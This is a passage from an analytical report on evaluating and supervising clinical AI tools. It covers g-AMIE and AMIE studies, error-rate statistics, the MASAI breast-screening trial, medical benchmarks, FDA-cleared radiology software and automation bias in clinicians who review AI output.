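Vedadi and colleagues then tested the whole system on 60 simulated cases. Trained actors played the patients, and each actor went through the same case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care physician. The clinicians had the same instructions as g-AMIE to withhold advice. Half of the cases involved conditions that physician assistants would normally diagnose or manage alone. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing whether g-AMIE or a clinician had written them.

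| Result across 60 cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave individual advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct, as judged by an automated rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

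g-AMIE withheld advice in 54 consultations, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 55. None of g-AMIE's six doubtful consultations contained definite advice. In one borderline reply, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of his blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one rater judged each consultation, and the medical students often disagreed, so another rater might have changed a few results in either direction.

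The physicians' poor score reflects habit more than ability. They normally give advice themselves, many learned in medical school to form a diagnosis while taking the history, and they received no training in withholding advice for the study. g-AMIE also had a screen that rewrote its messages, and the physicians did not. The comparison therefore can't show whether the instructions or the screen did more to keep g-AMIE from giving advice.

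The limit didn't seem to make g-AMIE's interviews worse. It covered 64.2% of the "red flag" questions examiners had listed for each case, more than either group of clinicians did. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities. A nervous patient might dislike that answer, although the actors preferred g-AMIE to the clinicians.

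### From consultations to turns

A 10% breach rate per consultation sounds high, but the rate per reply is much lower. Let p be the chance that any one turn contains a breach. If turns are independent, a consultation of n turns has no breach with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 30-turn consultation with a 10% chance of a breach:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.90, so p = 1 − 0.90^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035, or about 0.35% per turn.

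The per-turn estimate depends on the length of the conversation. The earlier AMIE conversations averaged about 13 turns, and at that length the same calculation gives 0.8% per turn. The sample is also small. Six breaches in 60 consultations are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 20% per consultation, or 0.17% to 0.74% per turn over 30 turns.

A screen can be very accurate turn by turn and still fail fairly often over a whole conversation. If 0.35% of turns contained a breach, a 60-turn consultation would have a 19% chance of containing at least one. Reducing the chance to 1% for a 30-turn consultation would require a rate of roughly one breach in 3,000 turns. Breaches are also hard to find by sampling. At the 0.35% rate, a reviewer who read 100 random turns would have only about a 30% chance of seeing one.

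Assuming that turns are independent is convenient but probably wrong. A patient who badly wants a diagnosis is likely to ask for it several times, so the risk would be concentrated in certain conversations and moments, especially near the end, when g-AMIE invites questions. Developers would do better to test those moments heavily than average turns.

### Handing the case to a person

Every method so far leaves some cases that the software shouldn't handle. Escalation sends those cases to a clinician, and the designs differ mainly in what triggers the escalation.

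UpDoc uses a fixed rule that locks the app for any symptom outside the plan. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan, sends every reply to a general practitioner, who has 15 minutes to rate it and can take over the conversation. A fixed rule is predictable but catches only what its designers thought of. A system that has to detect when it cannot answer can miss cases where it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Having a physician rate every reply takes a lot of time.

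g-AMIE sends every case to a physician, but only after the interview ends. The physician sees the transcript, a note in the standard order (the patient's account, the objective findings, the assessment and the plan) and the draft message. After making any edits, the physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The software lets the model produce only notes that fit a set template, and any section without information must be marked as such. The template ensures that a note has an allergy section, but that section can still contain a false statement. Vedadi and colleagues found invented or misremembered details at rates of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the physicians. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, partly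 because that symptom was missing.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultations came from an earlier study, so the saving is an estimate based on two separate experiments. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier.

The physicians' edits lowered the quality of g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in 21.7% of cases (13 of 60) and raised it in only 6.7% (4 of 60), but tended to improve the diagnoses from the two human groups. Some of this is to be expected when the first draft is already good, since there is more room to make it worse. The independent raters may also have wanted different things from a note than the reviewing physicians did, and the physicians consistently corrected the invented details. Still, designers who rely on a physician's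 sign-off can't assume that the signed version is better than the draft.

Several of the reviewing physicians also wanted to escalate care from the same screen by phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance, but they could only send the message or ask for a follow-up. In the notes, across all three groups, raters found few plans that escalated care unnecessarily and several that failed to escalate it when they should have. Failing to escalate is the worse error for a tool whose main safeguard is handing over to people.

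### AMIE with real patients

A later study tested AMIE with clinic patients instead of actors and gave it a wider task. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. This time AMIE showed patients possible diagnoses, as suggestions to discuss with their doctor. The researchers withheld its full management plans from patients and doctors. AMIE ran on a general Gemini model with no extra medical training, so its role depended on prompts, the study's rules and a supervisor.

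A physician supervised each chat by watching it live over a shared screen. Physicians were told to stop a chat if someone was at risk of harm, if AMIE was causing the patient serious distress, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. They never had to stop one, but on three occasions they added something for the patient. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for referring to a past operation as a future one.

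Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which a busy clinic would notice. The record also covers two models, because the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters, expecting little loss of performance. Although AMIE's task stayed the same, a supervisor would have had good reason to restart the count after the switch.

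The study also shows how an input check can fail when software interviews patients. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone coming about their mental health, since earlier simulations hadn't tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. During the chat, two of the 114 patients who started turned out to belong to one of these groups. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to talk about. LumineticsCore can reject a blurred photograph before giving a result, but a patient's real reason for coming may emerge only halfway through the interview.

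AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases that the researchers could follow up, and ranked it first in 55. Physicians who rated the plans without knowing their origin found AMIE's about as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the doctors reported that they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

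Having a live physician for every chat is reasonable in a first study, but it would save no time in routine care. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot with patient actors in which AMIE used live sound and video as well as text, so future input checks will have to handle problems such as bad camera angles as well as vague answers.

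## Testing and monitoring one task compared with many

To calculate an error rate, a supervisor needs the right answer for each case and the number of cases in which the tool could have gone wrong. A hospital can get both for a stroke alarm. It can check whether each scan shows a blockage in one of the listed arteries and whether the software sent an alert, and it knows how many scans went in. The studies of g-AMIE and AMIE produced dozens of figures, but none that a clinic could check every month to see whether the system was still working.

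### Error rates for a fixed task

A tool that looks for a disease can miss it or raise a false alarm, so one error rate isn't enough to describe its performance. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool doesn't flag.

- sensitivity = correct alerts ÷ all patients with the disease
- specificity = patients correctly left unflagged ÷ all patients without the disease

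Viz.AI's stroke alarm had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. A developer can change how suspicious a scan must look before the software sends an alert, which usually raises one of these figures and lowers the other.

How often an alert is right also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a blockage. At Viz.AI's rates, the software would correctly flag about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 94 of the other 900, so slightly more than half of the alerts would be false. Companies often test on sets in which half the scans show the disease, so the share of correct alerts will be lower in a hospital where the disease is less common.

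With a fixed task, a supervisor can also notice when a tool gets worse. If a tool handles 500 cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes about ten errors. If the error rate doubles, the supervisor will see about 20, a count that chance alone would produce in fewer than one month in 250. If the same 500 cases are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has 25 cases and, on average, half an error a month. Doubling the error rate on one task raises that average to only one error a month, and the supervisor will need a long time to tell the change from chance.

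Monitoring a tool also requires finding out eventually whether its output was correct. A stroke alarm can be checked quickly because a radiologist reads the scan anyway, but it may never become clear whether a chatbot was right to advise changing an antidepressant, since a patient who recovers on the new drug might have recovered on the old one.

### The rule of three

A tool that makes no errors in testing may still have an error rate above zero. Under the rule of three, if a tool makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 3/n.

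As in the g-AMIE calculation, the chance of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true error rate. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a tool makes no errors in 300 test cases, a tester can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%. Testing a stroke alarm this way is manageable. A system with 20 tasks, used in five patient groups that might respond differently (children or pregnant women, say), has 100 combinations of task and group. Testing each combination to the same standard takes 100 × 300 = 30,000 cases.

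All 30,000 cases would have to be error-free, which is difficult even for a good system. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 cases, and a single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%. Testing many combinations also makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. If the true error rate were 1% in all 100 combinations, about five would still have no errors in their 300 cases. To be 95% confident in all 100 bounds at once, the tester would need about 760 error-free cases per combination, or 76,000 altogether.

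But the tester needs all 30,000 cases only if performance on one task doesn't help predict performance on another. A model that extracts a glucose reading correctly from adults' notes will probably do so from teenagers' notes too, and a tester who assumes this can use fewer cases. The tester could instead run 300 mixed cases and bound the average error rate at 1%. But that would put only three cases in each combination, so the system could fail completely at a rare task and still pass.

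### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Some of the best evidence for any narrow tool comes from breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial, which compared this with a system in which AI helped decide how many radiologists were needed. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

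The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software never cleared a woman on its own, so the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

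The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting them requires a long wait, but it is the most direct way to find out what screening missed.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
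| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group narrowly met the target because the top of that range was below 20%, but the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the number counted but suggests stronger evidence than the trial produced.

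The workload result is much clearer. Radiologists did 44% less screen-reading with AI. Lund University reports that 29% more cancers were detected. The rise in sensitivity was also statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. The published percentages imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them could help the women or lead to unnecessary treatment. It is somewhat reassuring that the gain in sensitivity appeared in invasive cancers and not in in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

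The MASAI trial was possible because the task was narrow. The researchers could choose one outcome in advance, count it in both groups and set a limit on how much worse the AI group could do. Even so, the trial needed about 106,000 women and almost five years to rule out a 20% increase in one kind of error. The developer of a general assistant can't run a trial like that for every use. Long trials are a problem for narrow tools too, because a company may have replaced the software by the time the results appear.

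### Benchmarks for open-ended systems

Developers and researchers mostly test LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. For years, many medical benchmarks were examinations. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *MedHELM* that models scored about 99% on a standard set of licensing questions, while only 5% of evaluations used real patient records. With help from 29 clinicians, they listed 121 tasks that health workers do, such as writing a progress note, answering a patient's message or assigning billing codes.

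The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), covers nine models and 37 benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores varied considerably by type of work:

| Type of work | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
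| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

Models did best at extracting specific information from notes and badly at calculating medical values. A hospital that judged a model by its letters to patients would therefore misjudge its arithmetic. General rankings were also a poor guide to performance on medical tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but the 44th on MedHELM. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

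Part of the variation may come from the grading. Some benchmarks have one correct answer, but 13 require free text, which three LLMs grade for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The LLM graders' agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, at 0.43. The comparison used only 56 responses, and Bedi and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the 0.47. If doctors agree so weakly on whether a note is good, the task doesn't have a right answer in the way a stroke scan does. A score of 0.85 for note-writing doesn't mean that 15% of the notes are wrong.

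The 121 tasks also far outnumber the benchmarks. The tasks fall into 22 groups, 15 of which have only one benchmark each.

Newer benchmarks test models on actions instead of answers. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The model works in a copy of a patient record system, where it has to find the relevant data, reach a decision, place orders or prescriptions and write up the case. Each task takes an average of 27 steps using the record system's tools. Scoring programs then check the record itself, including whether the model prescribed the right drug at the right dose.

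The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, and 28% on all three of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, with a 46% chance of success each time, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 10%. So the model was dependable on some tasks and unreliable or very poor on others. A supervisor would want to know in advance which tasks are in each group, but three attempts per task are too few to tell. Models released since May may well score higher.

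*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a September benchmark built on artificial patient records, also found uneven performance. None of the ten models it tested came close to a perfect score on any task, and none was best on every task, although generally stronger models tended to rank higher.

Some new test sets are very large. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) lists one, EHR-Complex, with 52,000 tasks, more than the 30,000 in the example above. But these are all questions about a clinical database, so they give a precise estimate for one kind of work and little information about other kinds. A benchmark with only 100 tasks gives a less precise estimate. A model that passed all of them could still fail about 3% of the time on similar tasks, and more often on different ones.

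### What benchmarks leave unmeasured

Benchmark designers can calculate a model's error rate because they know which questions it was asked. Its error rate in a clinic depends on what the users there ask. A doctor might ask mostly about drug interactions, which the model handles well, or mostly about rare childhood diseases, which it doesn't. Without a record of those questions, nobody can convert benchmark scores into an error rate for a particular clinic.

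Results also change when the model has to hold a conversation. Both versions of MedHELM criticise HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, because the model answers once and can't ask a follow-up question. Liu and colleagues cite AgentClinic, which simulates conversations between doctors and patients, as evidence that diagnostic accuracy can fall to a tenth of its level on static questions. That figure is extreme and comes from older models, but diagnosis is easier from a complete, well-written case than from a patient who leaves things out.

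Most benchmarks also test a model on its own. They don't measure whether a doctor would notice a wrong dose or whether the patient would be harmed. MASAI measured how software and radiologists performed together, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

Monitoring after release could fill some of these gaps, but a general assistant produces little that can be counted. Reviewers can judge a sample of conversations, but this is slow and they often disagree. Complaints are easier to count, but they miss errors that nobody noticed.

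### One agent or many in the Mount Sinai study

If narrow tasks are easier to test, a developer might try to build a broad system out of narrow parts. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this at Mount Sinai in New York. In one arrangement, a single agent received a mixed batch of tasks and could use every tool. In the other, a controlling program sent each task to a separate agent that had only one tool.

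The researchers tested three kinds of task: finding a research abstract, extracting fields from a hospital discharge note and calculating a drug dose. Each task had one correct answer, and a program scored the responses by exact match. They ran batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks on four models, with ten batches of each size for every model and arrangement.

With five tasks, the separate agents were right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, those figures fell to 65.3% and 16.6%. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed between 91.4% and 96% accurate at every load when it worked as separate agents, but fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent.

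The single agent probably did worse because its context contained too much irrelevant text. It had to handle up to 80 unrelated problems and all their intermediate results, while each separate agent was given one problem. Formatting may also explain some of the drop, since several large batches on the two weaker models ended without a readable answer.

The result concerns how much work a model gets at once. It doesn't show that a model built for dosing is better at dosing, because both arrangements used the same general models. GPT-4.1-mini did equally well either way with five tasks, and a doctor who asks one question at a time is closer to that end of the range. Developers could avoid much of the problem by giving a single agent its tasks one after another and clearing its memory in between.

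Dividing the work among several agents makes oversight easier, whether or not it improves accuracy. Each agent does one task with one tool, so a supervisor can log every step, replay it and calculate a separate error rate for dosing. When a single agent does all the tasks, a wrong dose might result from something in an unrelated discharge note.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The four models were modest even at the time (the others were GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B), and current models generally handle long inputs better, so the gap at 80 tasks has probably narrowed. Studies of other multi-agent designs also give reason for caution. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, describes one medical benchmark on which teams of agents did not consistently beat advanced single models. On another, accuracy gains ranged from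 0.5% to 8.9%, none statistically significant, and the teams processed 10 to 100 times as much text.

Klang and colleagues, by contrast, found that at the highest load GPT-4.1-mini processed 65 times as much text as a single agent than it did as separate agents. The two findings are compatible if the other benchmark had several agents working on the same case, since the Mount Sinai agents divided a queue of unrelated cases. With five tasks, the separate agents were also about three times slower than the single agent, and they became faster only at higher loads. Outside medicine, *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* tested GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.5 on simulated Mars rover decisions and found lower overhead with one agent. That is weak evidence about hospitals, but it suggests that dividing the work still adds overhead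 with better models.

### The cost of many narrow tools

A hospital could instead buy a separate, well-tested tool for every task. The trouble is that false alerts add up. Suppose ten tools each look for a different disease with a specificity of 95%, and a healthy patient's scan goes through all of them. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

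If 20 tools each have a specificity of 95% and their errors are independent, a patient with none of the target conditions has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. To keep that chance at 5% with ten tools, each would need a specificity of about 99.5%, and raising specificity that far would usually lead to more missed cases.

The tools' errors may not be independent. A blurred scan could confuse several tools at once, in which case the false alerts would fall on fewer patients. If ten tools each gave false alerts for 5% of healthy patients, the share of healthy patients with at least one false alert would be 5% if all the tools erred on the same scans, and 50% if no two erred on the same scan. The true figure is somewhere in between, and a hospital can't work it out from the ten products' separate test results.

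Each tool also needs its own monitoring. Somebody has to collect the correct answers, calculate the error rates and investigate any change, and many hospitals may not have the staff to do this for ten tools. A new scanner could affect all ten, which might come from ten companies with different thresholds and update schedules.

Narrow tools don't reduce the total amount of testing. The number of cases required by the rule of three depends on the number of tasks and patient groups, not the number of products. Twenty single-task tools used in five patient groups need the same 30,000 error-free cases as one system that does all 20 tasks. But narrow tools let a hospital test in stages, starting with the two it needs most. When a company updates its stroke alarm, the test results for the other 19 tools still hold, which they might not if all 20 tasks shared a model.

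### Radiology software that looks for several diseases

Some recent radiology products fall between a single-task alarm and a general assistant. In January 2026 the FDA cleared Aidoc software that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent problems, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and spleen injury. Aidoc fine-tuned a foundation model on these problems, then locked it so that it doesn't change in use. Two months earlier, the FDA had cleared a product from a2z Radiology AI that looks for seven problems in the abdomen and pelvis. Both products send alerts that move a scan up the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

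These products do several things, but their possible outputs form a short list, so the companies could test each finding as if it were a separate tool. The FDA's summary of the Aidoc clearance describes 11 sets of 280 scans, one for each finding, with roughly half the scans in each set showing the problem. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. a2z used one set of 675 scans for all seven findings. Two radiologists read each scan, and a third decided when they disagreed, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics (2025).

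| | Aidoc | a2z |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 11 | 7 |
| Test scans | 1,769 in total, 280 per finding | 675, shared by all findings |
| Sensitivity, by finding | 94.0–99.3% | 88.9–98.0% |
| Specificity, by finding | 95.7–99.3% | 88.6–98.1% |
| Estimated chance of a false alert on a scan with none of the findings | 24% | 29% |

The estimates in the last row come from multiplying the specificities at each product's default or balanced setting (a2z offers only one setting for hydronephrosis, a swollen kidney). They are rough because they assume that errors are independent. Neither summary reports the combined rate, which is the one radiologists would notice. a2z could have measured it directly, since it used the same scans for every finding. Aidoc advertises roughly ten times fewer false alerts, but the FDA's summary contains no figure to confirm this.

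A hospital can reduce false alerts by choosing a stricter setting. At Aidoc's strictest setting for every finding, the same calculation gives a combined false-alert rate of about 3.5% instead of 24%. Sensitivity then ranges from 87.7% for small bowel obstruction, where the software would miss about one case in eight, to 96.6%.

The 3.5% is also less certain than it looks, because the calculation assumes a false-alert rate of zero for the seven of 11 findings that had no false alerts at the strictest setting. For diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, the software raised no false alerts in 134 scans without the disease, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3/134, or 2.2%. The FDA's summary gives an upper limit of 2.7% because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. If the true rate for each of the seven findings were even 1%, the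 total would rise by several percentage points.

The list of findings can also grow. In early 2026 the FDA reviewed another Aidoc product, which covers four findings, including a collapsed lung and a shoulder fracture. A hospital that used both products on the same patients would have more false alerts than either product's test results suggest.

A fixed list of findings lets a company retest the whole product after a change. The FDA allows a2z to retrain its software or alter parts of its design, within set limits, without a new application. Before releasing a new version, the company must retest all seven findings, and each must have a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Five must also pass a stricter test of how well the software separates scans with the disease from scans without it. But there is no limit on false alerts for the product as a whole. If each finding had a specificity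 of just over 80%, the product could raise a false alert on almost 80% of scans that showed none of the seven problems.

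## What human reviewers catch and miss

Aidoc and a2z rely on radiologists to catch their software's mistakes, and most other clinical AI tools rely on clinicians similarly. The clinician sees the output, forms or recalls an independent view of the case, compares the two, and accepts, edits or rejects the output. Without an independent view, the clinician can still judge whether the output sounds right, but LLMs also produce wrong answers that sound right.

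### Draft replies to patients

Some health systems use LLMs to draft doctors' replies to patient messages. The doctor reads each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation of this arrangement by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed the problem in each one, and only one physician addressed all four.

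The results don't show which step of the review failed, but it seems most likely that the doctors didn't form an independent view. A doctor who opens a message and finds a finished reply has little reason to work out what she would have written herself. Omissions are then especially hard to notice, because nothing in the text points to them. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. There were only four flawed drafts, so different errors could have changed the miss rate considerably.

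Thorough editing also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with clinicians' own replies. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details and left out relevant follow-up questions. Correcting a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. A hospital that adopts drafts to save time might therefore save more of it when its doctors check the drafts less carefully. Edits can also make an output worse, as they did with many of g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses.

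### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Research on automation bias began before LLMs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2012 systematic review, centred on clinical decision support, of how common the bias is, what influences it and what reduces it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how AI-suggested ratings affected mammogram readers.

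Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trust or Verify?* to measure the same bias in doctors who use an LLM, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

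The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other half, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points.

That gap probably overstates automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the physicians with flawed advice were not only exposed to errors but also lost useful help. A physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have had to solve three cases without the LLM's help. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects, but the trial didn't have one. The trial still suggests that a 20-hour course is not enough protection against flawed advice. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because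 the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

### When the reviewer answers first

An obvious remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the software's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

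After seeing CORA's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The results are less favourable if the doctors' role is to catch CORA's mistakes. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the doctor had started with the right answer, and kept it 31 times. In the other 44, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer, and none reached the right one. The doctors therefore ended up with the right answer in only 31 of the 92 decisions, about a third, which is similar to the result in the message simulation.

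Doctors accepted 44 of CORA's errors because they didn't know the answer, and 17 because they knew it but deferred to CORA. Warnings about automation bias can only help with the 17. The counts also imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, better than the doctors did with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises similar findings from three randomised trials of LLMs in diagnosis or patient management, in which doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

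The citations seem to have influenced whether doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. Doctors who judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain because a doctor who is already half persuaded may read a citation generously. Still, the result raises a concern about the FDA's fourth criterion for decision support, which depends on professionals reviewing the basis for a recommendation, because these doctors did review it and were sometimes misled by it. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fully prevent the harm.

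Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

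That is encouraging, but testing with deliberate errors may make the method look better than it is. The rating models had to spot mistakes that researchers had inserted, whereas an LLM's own mistakes may be ones that other LLMs share. The method could then show a green light for a wrong answer, which might reassure a doctor as much as a supportive citation does.

### Checking a narrow tool

None of these studies compared how many errors the same reviewers caught with a narrow tool and with a broad one, so the evidence on whether narrow tools are easier to supervise is indirect.

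The most useful comparison with CORA comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue under the microscope with and without AI predictions. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The researchers counted 12 readings in which a pathologist harmfully adopted a wrong prediction, or one for every ten wrong predictions. The figure for CORA is 17 out of 92, or nearly one in five.

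The difference fits what supporters of narrow tools would expect, but it is weak evidence for their view. The two studies involved different specialists and tasks, and the software differed in much more than breadth. The pathology figure also leaves out wrong predictions on cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

There are better reasons to expect narrow tools to be easier to check. If a stroke alarm flags the left middle cerebral artery, a radiologist can look at that artery on the scan. A doctor who checks a draft reply may have to search the patient's record for allergies, earlier test results and a colleague's old notes. She also needs to know the subject. Even dermatologists answering dermatology questions often had no correct answer of their own when CORA was wrong, and a general practitioner who asks a broad assistant about a rare childhood disease may be even less able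 to spot errors.

But a narrow tool's reliability can make its errors harder for a reviewer to catch. The lung software was wrong about once in every 44 readings, so a pathologist would usually see dozens of correct predictions before the next error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate limited attention. People probably won't keep giving their full attention to a tool that is rarely wrong.

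### Findings outside the tool's task

After finding one abnormality, a reader becomes less likely to notice another, an error radiologists call satisfaction of search. The error predates AI, but a tool that looks for a single finding might encourage it. A radiologist could confirm a blocked artery that the software flagged and overlook a small tumour that it was not designed to flag.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when the software was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, think this means that endoscopists wait for the markings instead of searching systematically. They add that the software doesn't warn endoscopists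 who withdraw the camera too fast or leave part of the bowel wall hidden.

Shorter eye movements don't necessarily mean missed lesions. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may use the attention they save to expose more of the bowel wall or decide which lesions matter.

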